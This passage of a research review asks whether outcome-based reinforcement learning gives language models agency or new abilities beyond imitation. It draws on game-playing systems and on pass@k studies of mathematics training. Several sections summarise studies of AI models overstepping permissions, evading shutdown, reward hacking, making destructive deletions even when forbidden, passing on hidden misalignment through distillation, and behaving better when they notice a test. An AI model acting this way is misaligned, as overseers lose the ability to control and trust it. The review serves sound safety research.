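Sheng and colleagues come closest on skill. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, for 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They then trained a second copy of the base model, without rewards, to imitate the answers saved from the first run, both right and wrong, in their original order. Its pass@k stayed close to that of the first. A copy trained on the same answers in reverse order improved quickly on a mathematics test, then fell back to about where it had started. The study compares abilities, including on science questions and logic puzzles, but does not test whether either copy oversteps.

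On agency, *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) has the closest design. It tests OLMo-3-7B-Think on the same 76 tasks at 16 points in the model's later training, including 13 partway through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The tasks test for reasoning about things like evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. This design can detect changes that a comparison of the first and last versions would miss. However, the versions differ in skill as well as training, and none of them is an imitation of the final model.

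*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used both kinds of training to study how bad behaviour spreads. It rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for insecure code or inaccurate advice, and trained GPT-4o by imitation. Because the models differ, a difference in their behaviour could come from the model, the training or both.

### Why a difference could mislead

More outcome training usually also makes a model more capable, so it may overstep more often only because it is more able to. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for this by measuring how readily a model uses an ability it has. Suppose the outcome copy can get around a permission check in 80% of trials when asked to, and does so unasked in 20%. The base model can do it in 10% and does so unasked in 2.5%. The outcome copy oversteps eight times as often, but both use the ability in a quarter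 of the cases where they could. Matching the copies on programming ability doesn't remove this problem, because they may still differ in their ability to get around permissions.

Measures of this kind fail when a goal is out of reach. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Even the best possible cheese-seeker would find nothing there, so comparing the mouse with it can't show whether the mouse is pursuing cheese or wandering at random. Researchers should therefore first check that a model can do what they are tempting it to do.

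Two copies of a model can also reach equal skill after different amounts of training. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code causes bad behaviour in unrelated situations. They found that it appeared after models had nearly finished learning the task, and that stopping earlier prevented it while keeping 93% of task performance on average. If one copy keeps training long after its skill levels off and the other stops at that point, they may score the same on the task but behave differently elsewhere. The fairest comparison would use several versions of each copy, saved at different points in training.

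Even harmless training can change a model's behaviour outside the task it was trained on. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) pairs nearly every harmful dataset with a harmless one that has the same prompts, subject and format. The harmless sets mostly caused little change, but one model trained on secure code shifted by 0.275 on the study's measure of misbehaviour, more than the overall 0.233 for the harmful sets. A matched experiment needs similar controls, because without them an effect of practising code may be mistaken for an effect of outcome training.

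Pretraining text also contains many stories about AIs that deceive people and seize power. Both copies were trained on these stories, so the stories alone can't explain a difference between them, but outcome training might make a model more likely to behave like the AIs in the stories. One way to test this is to change the training text. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a model on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then gave it coding problems whose tests it could cheat, with a version without the loopholes as a control. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small model from scratch on artificial data. With more "misaligned" examples in pretraining, later misalignment on a hard task spread more widely. "Misaligned" here only meant following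 an alternative answer rule, so the result is at best suggestive about the effect of science fiction.

The starting model also matters. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) points out that training a model on its own attempts can reinforce only behaviour that the model already sometimes produces. If earlier safety training has made overstepping extremely rare, the outcome copy may never try it and so never be rewarded for it. An experiment that starts from a safety-trained chatbot could therefore show no agency, even if the same experiment on a raw base model would show plenty.

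Ambiguous instructions are a particular problem for shutdown tests. A model told to finish ten problems and then warned that the machine will shut down after the fifth may keep the machine running because it takes the first instruction to have priority. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) notes that a preference for staying on in such a test doesn't demonstrate a motive of self-preservation. Tests are more informative when they vary how clear the instruction is. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) tested whether agents delete things unnecessarily, using 100 tasks where deletion was optional, 20 that forbade it and 20 that required it. An agent that deletes only when the choice is open may just have a bad habit, but one that also deletes when told not to is harder to excuse.

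Models may also notice that they are being tested, especially when the scenario is obviously artificial. Outcome training could make a model better at noticing. The outcome copy might then behave well in the test and worse in ordinary use, and the experiment would underestimate the difference. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to turn any record of an agent's work into a shutdown test, so researchers could start from records of ordinary jobs.

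### What the imitator inherits

The imitation copy may learn to plan from what it imitates, and this is the hardest confound to remove. If the transcripts contain lines like "this failed, so I'll find another way", a good imitator learns to look for other ways too. Removing such sentences may not be enough. Dang and colleagues trained a teacher model to prefer deletion, had it carry out safe tasks, and discarded every transcript that contained a deletion-related word or tool. A student trained on the rest still chose a destructive action first on 35.5% of the ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The rate varied from 8.8% to 59.8% across the three training runs, so we would learn little from an experiment with one run per copy.

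Askin and colleagues found that a student can inherit misalignment even if it writes all the text itself and the teacher only supplies the probability of each word. With the same teacher, changing the training data affected how much misalignment the student picked up, but the teacher determined where the misalignment showed most strongly. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that hidden traits can also become easier to recover as the student trains on more of the teacher's output.

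Earlier work found this kind of hidden transfer mainly between models that share a base model, as the models in the matched experiment do. Researchers could instead train the imitation copy on human solutions or on the outputs of a model with no outcome training, but it might then lose more of its older abilities than the copy trained by reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues found this difference when they compared reinforcement learning with ordinary imitation at equal skill on a new task. The loss tracked how far a model had moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence on the new task. The disadvantage disappeared when the imitator learned from the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning.

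So an imitation copy trained on the outcome copy's transcripts may inherit its agency, while one trained on transcripts from elsewhere may lose some of its other abilities, making the outcome copy look better on unfamiliar problems than it is. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) adds that imitation can generalise as well as reinforcement learning if the data are suitable, so a poor result from an imitation copy might only reflect poorly chosen examples. The best design would probably use both kinds of imitation copy. If the outcome copy oversteps more than either, neither inherited agency nor lost abilities would easily explain the difference.

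## Game-playing systems, where the source of skill can be traced

It's hard to trace where a language model got a particular skill, because its training text covers almost everything. This is much easier with board games and puzzles, where researchers know which games a program learned from, whether it searches before it moves, and who won. The main results are AlphaGo Zero, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind published in 2017, and follow-up chess experiments on the role of search, mostly from 2024. Work in 2025 and 2026 has largely examined what happens inside the trained networks.

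### Learning from self-play

Earlier versions of AlphaGo, which play the board game Go, began by learning from thousands of human games, according to DeepMind (2017). AlphaGo Zero had only the rules and began with random moves. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe how it learned, in a loop of three steps:

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move, it runs a tree search, which tries out possible continuations.
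2. The search produces a probability for each move. These probabilities usually favour much stronger moves than the network's first choice.
3. Training adjusts the network to match the search's probabilities and to predict who won the game. The improved network then guides the next round of searches.

For any position, the network gives a probability for each move and a prediction of the winner. The search uses both. It runs 1,600 simulations per move, each of which follows a path from the current position. At every step, it takes the move with the highest value of

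$$Q(s,a) + U(s,a), \qquad U(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$P(s,a)$ is the probability the network first gave to move $a$ in position $s$, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried that move. $Q(s,a)$ is the average evaluation of the positions the search reached through it. So the search starts with moves the network favours, then concentrates on moves that led to highly evaluated positions.

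Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 30%. The search tries A first, but the positions that follow look bad, so B gets 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations. If the search's probabilities are proportional to these counts, B gets 75%. Training then raises the network's probability for B, so the next search can start with B and use its simulations on the positions that follow.

The training step minimises

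$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the game's result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and $v$ is the network's prediction of it. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ match the search's probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The last term penalizes large weights $\theta$, to keep the network from fitting its training games too closely.

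The second term is imitation learning. The network copies a stronger player, which is the same network with search added. It can keep improving this way because the search keeps finding better moves to copy, and the results of real games correct its evaluations. AlphaGo Zero needed both imitation and learning from outcomes, so the contrast between them is less sharp than it sounds.

After three days of training and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. This network predicted expert moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

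AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered standard human corner sequences, then later played previously unknown variations more often. It learned to handle ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, only much later in training. Both facts would be hard to explain if its skill had come from people.

### What search adds during play

A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, reached an Elo rating of 5,185 when it searched before each move. Without search, the same network played the move it gave the highest probability, and its rating was 3,055. On the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning.

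The gap is 2,130 points. If every 200 points triples the odds, the version with search would be favoured by more than 100,000 to 1. Nobody could check that figure by playing games, but the difference is clearly very large. Both versions have the same weights, so the search improved play by using the same learned knowledge of Go to compare the results of possible moves.

This counts somewhat against the view that outcome-directed reasoning mainly adds agency, because the search increased capability by making the system far better at the task it already had. But the search depended heavily on the network. Early in training, before the network had learned anything, the program used the same kind of search and played randomly.

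Even without search, the network's rating of 3,055 was only slightly below the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the program that used search to beat the European champion in 2015. However, the network had learned to pick moves by training on the results of earlier searches. The 2,130-point gap therefore measures only what search added during play and understates its total contribution.

Chess programs show a similar pattern. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran a tournament that included AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method. Each program played in three ways: playing the network's first choice, picking the move whose resulting position the network rated best, and running a search of 400 simulations.

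| Program | First choice | Best-rated position | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

These Elo ratings are not comparable with the Go ratings, but within each row they rise as the program does more to compare results. Even looking at only the immediate consequences of each move added more than 100 points.

AlphaZero also showed that the learning method was not specific to Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it reached superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) within 24 hours, again knowing only the rules. But the generality is in the training method. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network AlphaZero trained for chess cannot play Go well.

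### Chess skill borrowed from a search engine

Ruoss and colleagues tested how much of this skill a network could have without searching. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, evaluate every legal move in every position. This gave them 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict these estimates. When playing, the network chose the legal move with the highest predicted value.

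The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 puzzles. Memorization can't explain the puzzle result, because only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data.

The network's chess skill still depended on search. The network learned to predict the results of Stockfish's searches, which took 50 milliseconds per move and about 8,864 days of computing in total, so much of the searching was done before the game started. This is a clear example of tailcalled's claim that imitation gets its abilities from what it imitates. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) likewise describes the project as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer.

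The network also remained weaker than the engine it learned from, with a tournament rating of 2,299 against Stockfish's 2,711. Ruoss and colleagues note that the method needs a strong engine and is unlikely to do much better than that engine. A 2025 follow-up, *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained another searchless model on answers from Stockfish 17, so that model's skill also came from an engine that searches.

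Even without search, the way the network chooses moves fits the usual definition of outcome-directed reasoning. It predicts how likely each legal move is to win and picks the best, without working through the moves between that choice and the end of the game.

This had a side effect, which showed that a system can judge each move very well and still be bad at carrying out a plan. In an overwhelming position, several moves all look certain to win, and the network has no memory of its previous plan. It could switch between winning plans without finishing any of them, and sometimes it drew or even lost. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them seemed more than 99% likely to win.

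### How far an imitator can outplay its examples

The Stockfish-trained network learned from a player better than itself. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) instead trained transformers only on the games of weak human players. The models had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in written records of Lichess games. The training data did not include board positions, and nothing in training rewarded winning.

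One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, and another on games by players rated up to 1,300. Both reached a rating of about 1,500. The first model was rated about 500 points above the best players it had learned from, enough to score roughly 94% against them.

The explanation is a kind of majority vote. A language model chooses its output at random according to its predicted probabilities, and a setting called temperature, $\tau$, controls how random the choice is. The standard method raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a low temperature, the model almost always gives the most probable answer.

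Suppose 40% of players would find the winning move in some position, while 30% would make one mistake and 30% another. A model that imitates them perfectly plays the winning move 40% of the time. Lowering the sampling temperature to $\tau = 0.1$ raises that share to about 90%, because the winning move is more common than either mistake. But if the 60% who err all make the same mistake, the same temperature reduces the share to less than 2%.

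Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a model that reproduces the average of its experts' choices cannot beat the best expert. Lowering the sampling temperature makes this possible. In their experiments, models outperformed the players in their training data only at low temperatures, and most of the gain came from a few positions where a blunder would have badly hurt the player's chances.

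The model that learned from players rated up to 1,500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in its data, since voting helps only if people make different mistakes. The 500-point gain fits tailcalled's prediction that imitators could go somewhat beyond the people they copy, though it is more than "slightly". AlphaGo Zero went much further and kept improving after it had passed every human, whereas voting can't find a move that none of the players would consider.

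### Look-ahead inside a chess network

AlphaZero's search runs outside its network, in code that people wrote and can read. It is harder to tell whether the network itself learns to look ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) investigates this in the chess engine Leela with its search switched off. Leela's network has 15 layers and represents each of the 64 squares separately, so researchers can examine what it computes about one square at a time.

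The experiment used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker version of it doesn't, because these are more likely to require looking ahead. Each has a best line of play, in which the player moves, the opponent replies and the player moves again. If Leela looks ahead, it should hold information about that third move while it is still choosing the first.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues slightly changed the board, for example by removing a piece, so that a different move was best. They then copied Leela's internal activity for one square from the changed board into its computation for the original board. If Leela then became much less likely to choose the correct move, that square must have held important information.

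In the tenth layer, the square where the third move would land mattered far more than most others. Replacing its activity reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would turn a 50% probability into about 13%. The largest effect from any other square, leaving out the changed square and the first move's destination, averaged only 0.55.

They also found a component in the twelfth layer that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting just one of its 4,096 numbers to zero often did more damage than setting all the others to zero. A simple classifier that read the network's internal activity identified the third move's destination 92% of the time, compared with 15% when it read an untrained copy of the network.

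The three findings are strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in some positions, but they don't show that it does so in every position, since the researchers picked puzzles where look-ahead was likely. The study also didn't test whether Leela compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it does. When Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one of two good lines, Leela often switched to the other. Cruz also found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, though they were weak at that distance and varied a lot between types of position.

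However, Jenner and colleagues mention that this version of Leela learned by imitating the search results of an earlier model. It may therefore have learned to look ahead by copying a system that does, much as a student model can pick up planning from the transcripts it imitates. Leela is good evidence that training can put look-ahead into a network, but not that rewards alone would have done so.

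### When the plan loses to habit

A network can also find the right move and then not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) checked which move Leela would have played if it had stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer, but a different move ranked first at the end. Look-ahead was still working in these positions, but the last layers increasingly favour safe play, and 87.3% of the puzzles required a sacrifice.

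In 97% of cases, Leela evaluated the position after the correct move as better than the position after the move it chose. When the researchers weakened the preference for safety, Leela solved 71.7% of these puzzles. To check whether Leela was just doing what it had been trained to do, they also ran the search that would have supplied the training answer. That search favored the correct move 99.4% of the time.

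*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in a newer Leela network. The network gave a move that wins immediately a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gave another move, apparently because it put too much weight on defending a pawn.

In Leela, learned habits sometimes override look-ahead, so showing that a network contains a planner doesn't show that it will always behave like one. This gives some support to the idea of shaped cognition, in which training instils ways of acting that don't depend on calculating results. But it isn't very reassuring, because the habit in this case made Leela worse at chess, and Leela's full search recovers the correct moves if it has enough time.

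### A planner that nobody built

Sokoban is a better test of whether outcome training can create planning. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the level unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned Sokoban by reinforcement learning. The network was "model-free", meaning that its designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a search procedure. It also had no planner to imitate. The paper counts the network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

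The researchers first trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's internal activity, the direction from which the player would next step onto each square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. These classifiers did far better than ones that saw only the board. When they drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

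The network appeared to extend its routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and to replace a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made it wait for five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate. During training, the network began to form these plans at about the same time as it began to solve more levels when made to wait first.

The most convincing evidence comes from changing the network's plans. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's internal activity to represent the long route. Changes to the last layer made the player take the long route and solve the level 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. For box-pushing routes, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. The effect on these routes was weaker in the first layer, at 56.2% compared with 31.5%.

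*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later explained part of the mechanism in a network of this kind. Some of the network's connections encode how each action changes a position, which amounts to part of a world model. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a planned route and erase its last steps, so that another route can replace it.

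This is about as close as anyone has come to observing outcome training produce the kind of learned optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues predicted. It supports the premise that such training can produce a system that plans, even when nobody intends it, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The conditions here favored planning. Players who don't plan do badly at Sokoban, and the network's design gave it extra time to compute before each move and a layout that matched the grid. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

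### Goals that stay inside the game

AlphaGo Zero is the best evidence that learning from outcomes can create abilities that nobody supplied. It started from random play, so there was no earlier skill for training to make more reliable. But Go is close to an ideal case for this kind of learning, because the program could try any move on a perfect copy of the game, the rules determined the winner, and it could play 29 million games in 40 days. By contrast, a company or research project can take years to produce results, people may disagree about whether it succeeded, and nobody can run it a million times. The Sokoban network had to learn the effects of its actions for itself, but it too could practise as much as it needed in a simulation whose rules never changed.

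We can learn much less about dangerous agency from these systems. AlphaZero is trained only to win, but like any chess program, it can consider only legal moves. The fact that it does no harm outside the game is therefore no evidence that training on outcomes is safe. A system can pursue results beyond its task only if it has information about something beyond that task, and a language model has a great deal of information about the world before it is trained with rewards.

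## Whether outcome training gives language models new abilities

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, a language model begins outcome training after pretraining on a large share of what people have written about mathematics and programming. Since 2025, researchers have argued about whether outcome training adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Most of their evidence comes from mathematics problems.

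### How training with verifiable rewards works

The Chinese company DeepSeek described the best-known example in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and trained it on mathematics, programming and logic problems without giving it any worked solutions to copy. They called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each training step had four parts:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems, reasoning in writing before it gave a final answer.
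2. A program scored the answers. In mathematics it compared the final answer with the known one, and in programming it ran tests. It also gave points for keeping the reasoning separate from the answer.
3. The training procedure compared each answer's score with the scores of the other 15 answers to the same problem.
4. It adjusted the model's weights to make the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable, with limits on how far the model could move.

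The comparison in the third part uses the formula

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

where $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and we count only correctness, each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, it gets about +3.9, so a rare success has more influence. The number applies to the whole answer, including any bad reasoning that happened to precede a correct result.

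If all 16 of a model's answers to a problem are wrong, they receive equal scores and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of solving it at least once in 16. This kind of training therefore mostly strengthens answers that the model already gives occasionally, though practice on easier problems may eventually enable it to solve a harder one.

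DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without being shown how.

R1-Zero's pretraining text might have included similar reasoning written by other AI models. DeepSeek tested this with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released before the first reasoning models. After about 10,000 steps of outcome training, it scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version its developers had tuned to follow instructions. So a model can learn to reason at length without copying a reasoning model. But the starting model matters a great deal, because two other small models that DeepSeek tried did not improve on AIME.

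### Learning from results or from R1

DeepSeek then compared two ways of improving a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one copy on outcomes for more than 10,000 steps. It trained another without rewards, by having it imitate about 800,000 examples produced with DeepSeek-R1, a more polished successor to R1-Zero. Training one model on another's output is called distillation.

| Test | Trained on outcomes | Trained to imitate R1 |
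|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Imitation beat outcome training on every test, but the imitator's teacher had itself learned by outcome training, on a base model about twenty times larger. The table is therefore consistent with tailcalled's claim that imitation passes on abilities that a process like outcome training produced earlier. It counts against a simpler version of the source view, in which rewards would produce the same skill in any model given enough steps.

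Distillation is encouraging for the conversion view because it lets a developer transfer most of a reasoning model's skill to a second model without ever rewarding the second model for results. But someone still had to reward the original model, the teacher, for results, and the student may pick up the teacher's agency from its transcripts. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical, but that going beyond human intelligence may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

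### One attempt and 256 attempts

These results don't establish whether R1-Zero's abilities were new. To test whether outcome training adds abilities, researchers compare a model's pass@k before and after training. Pass@k is the chance of solving a problem at least once in $k$ attempts, averaged over all the problems in a test.

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test. After outcome training, its chance rises to 60% on 80% of the problems and falls to zero on the rest.

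| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 48% |
| 10 | 18% | 80% |
| 80 | 80% | 80% |
| 256 | 99% | 80% |

The trained model is far more useful if you want one answer. But the base model can solve almost every problem if it gets enough attempts, and it overtakes the trained model at about 80.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models solved more problems than their base models when given few attempts, but fewer when given many. They found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one of their own training runs, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share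 of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

A base model can get a numerical answer right by guessing, so the researchers read its reasoning on problems that it rarely solved. For 24 of 25 such problems from a set of school mathematics questions, the model produced at least one correct solution with valid reasoning. The trained models also did not seem to reason in unfamiliar ways. On two AIME problems, the base model already gave their answers a fairly high probability.

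Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they studied makes models more efficient without giving them new reasoning abilities. By contrast, a model trained by distillation to imitate R1 stayed ahead of its base model however many attempts both had. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods and suggested that larger scale, better exploration or tasks with many rounds of feedback might change it.

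A model that learns to solve 5 new problems but loses the ability to solve 10 old ones will also fall behind at high $k$, so the crossing doesn't show that the model learned nothing new. To find out, we have to look at the problems one by one.

### Whether the crossing is real

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, rechecked the published evidence with stricter statistics. Yang counted a crossover as real only if there was strong evidence that the trained model was ahead of its base model at some number of attempts and behind it at a larger number. Of nine public models tested under commonly used length limits, only one met this standard, and it no longer did after a correction for the number of models tested. Yue and colleagues had analysed four of the nine.

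Failing the test doesn't prove there was no crossing, because some of these comparisons had little chance of detecting one. The limit on answer length also affected the results. Base models tend to ramble, so they reach the limit more often, and the checker marks unfinished answers wrong. For one model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, there was no crossing at a limit of 8,000 tokens, a doubtful one at 16,000 and a clear one at 32,000.

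For a cleaner comparison, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems, removed any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training set, and allowed long answers. Two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters beat their base model by 7.6 and 11.4 percentage points when given one attempt per problem, but fell about 2 points behind it when given 128. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss. So the narrowing that Yue and colleagues reported does occur in some models, but it is small there and not universal.

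The losses were also concentrated in a few problems. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, one of the small models solved the first in 105 attempts and never solved the second. Solve rates rose on most hard problems but fell to zero on about 3% of them. Without that 3%, neither small model would have fallen behind.

On these lost problems, the trained models usually finished their answers and kept giving the same wrong one. In 125 of 128 attempts at one geometry problem, the model's written reasoning included the necessary step, that two regions overlap, but the model then rejected it and returned to the obvious wrong answer. Even when Yang supplied the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to some of these problems, the model finished correctly only 17.2% of the time.

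This fits how the training works. If a model usually makes the same mistake on a problem, training on other problems can strengthen the tendencies that lead to that mistake. Once the model stops producing the right answer, the reward has no correct attempts to reinforce.

Yang also trained several copies of one small base model and gave them up to 4,096 attempts at each of 3,000 new problems. The four copies trained with rewards fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts, but at 4,096 they had solved only 10 to 17 fewer problems, a gap too small to rule out chance. A copy trained on reference solutions solved 24 more than the base model. On a single attempt, however, the best reward-trained copy improved on the base model by almost twice as much as the copy trained on reference solutions.

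### Training for longer and exploring more

One reply to Yue and colleagues was that their models hadn't trained for long enough, or on enough kinds of task. Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA developed a method called ProRL for much longer training runs and argued that it does expand what a model can solve. Long runs are hard to keep stable. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes one in which programming scores suddenly collapsed. The remedy was to reset the reference model, an earlier version of the model that training penalizes it for differing from.

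Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, compared two ProRL models with their base model problem by problem, usually allowing thousands of attempts. They found real gains, including on one type of graph-colouring puzzle where the trained model stayed ahead of the base model up to the largest number of attempts. On another type, training raised accuracy on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but the base model also solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts.

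Losses outnumbered gains, however. The second ProRL model solved 48 problems that the base model never solved, and failed on 175 that the base model did solve. The rates were closer than these counts suggest, because the base model had already solved about three quarters of the problems. The ProRL model solved about 6% of the problems the base model never solved, and failed on about 7% of those it did.

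The base model in this comparison, which Yang also used for the 1.5-billion-parameter models, had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1. When it solves a problem in one of thousands of attempts, the skill may come from R1's outcome training. If such a "base model" already has an ability, the latest round of rewards didn't create it, but the ability didn't necessarily come from human text.

Later work suggests that how a model explores matters more than how many steps it trains for. *BroRL* (2025) starts from a ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps. With further training at 16 attempts per problem, its average mathematics score rose from 61.69 to 62.08, then fell to 62.02. Training with 512 attempts per problem made it improve again. This is unsurprising, because a larger set of attempts is more likely to include a success. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts on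 average, 16 attempts include a success about 8% of the time, and 512 attempts about 92% of the time.

The effect of training also depends on the choice of problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that ordinary outcome training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed in 256 attempts. A second experiment trained the model only on the hardest group of problems, those it had failed in all eight attempts, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's. Training on easier problems could lower pass@256, because the model became more certain of answers it already had.

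*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise claims to give models abilities that their base models lack, by choosing problems based on what each model can already solve. But 256 failures in a row don't show that a model can't solve a problem, because a model with a true success rate of 1 in 1,000 will fail that many times about 77% of the time.

So outcome training can enable a model to solve problems that it otherwise wouldn't solve in any realistic number of attempts. In most published runs, this effect is small compared with the gain in reliability, and the usual training method partly counteracts it. The effect is smaller than the source view predicts for language models, but larger than a strict version of the conversion view allows. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that results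 often conflict because some base models were already much better suited to the test than others.

### Getting the same skill without the training

If the base model already has the abilities, researchers should be able to bring them out without rewards. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to do this by changing only how a base model chooses its answer. They raised the probability of each complete answer to a power, which favours answers that were already likely. If one answer is twice as probable as another, raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes it 16 times as probable.

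This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each word separately without considering what could follow it. There are too many possible answers to list, so the method repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and tends to keep changes that make the whole answer more probable. On a single attempt, it matched and sometimes beat a model trained by reinforcement learning, without further training or an answer checker.

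Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, built a hybrid in which a base model writes the text and a reasoning model's internal activity determines when to push it toward a particular step, such as checking a result. The push adds a learned set of numbers to the base model's internal activity. If the hybrid performs like the reasoning model, the base model could already carry out the steps and lacked only the ability to time them. But the researchers fitted those numbers to the reasoning model's choices of words, so they may give the hybrid some of that model's skill.

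*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) weakens Karan and Du's result, finding that their sampling method does not consistently recover the gain from outcome training on AIME problems. It also strengthens the idea about timing, because a different intervention recovered 90.5% of the gain by changing few of the base model's words. The base model wrote the answer, but the researchers substituted the trained model's top choice of word wherever it differed from the base model's, which was at roughly 4% of positions.

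The experiment shows that the base model can carry out nearly all of the reasoning once something else makes a few decisions for it. This doesn't mean that the base model already had 96% of the skill. If a grandmaster chose one move in every 25 for a weaker player, and the weaker player then won, we wouldn't say that the weaker player had known how to win. Whether making those few decisions counts as a new ability depends partly on how we define "ability", but in practice the base model doesn't solve the problem without them.

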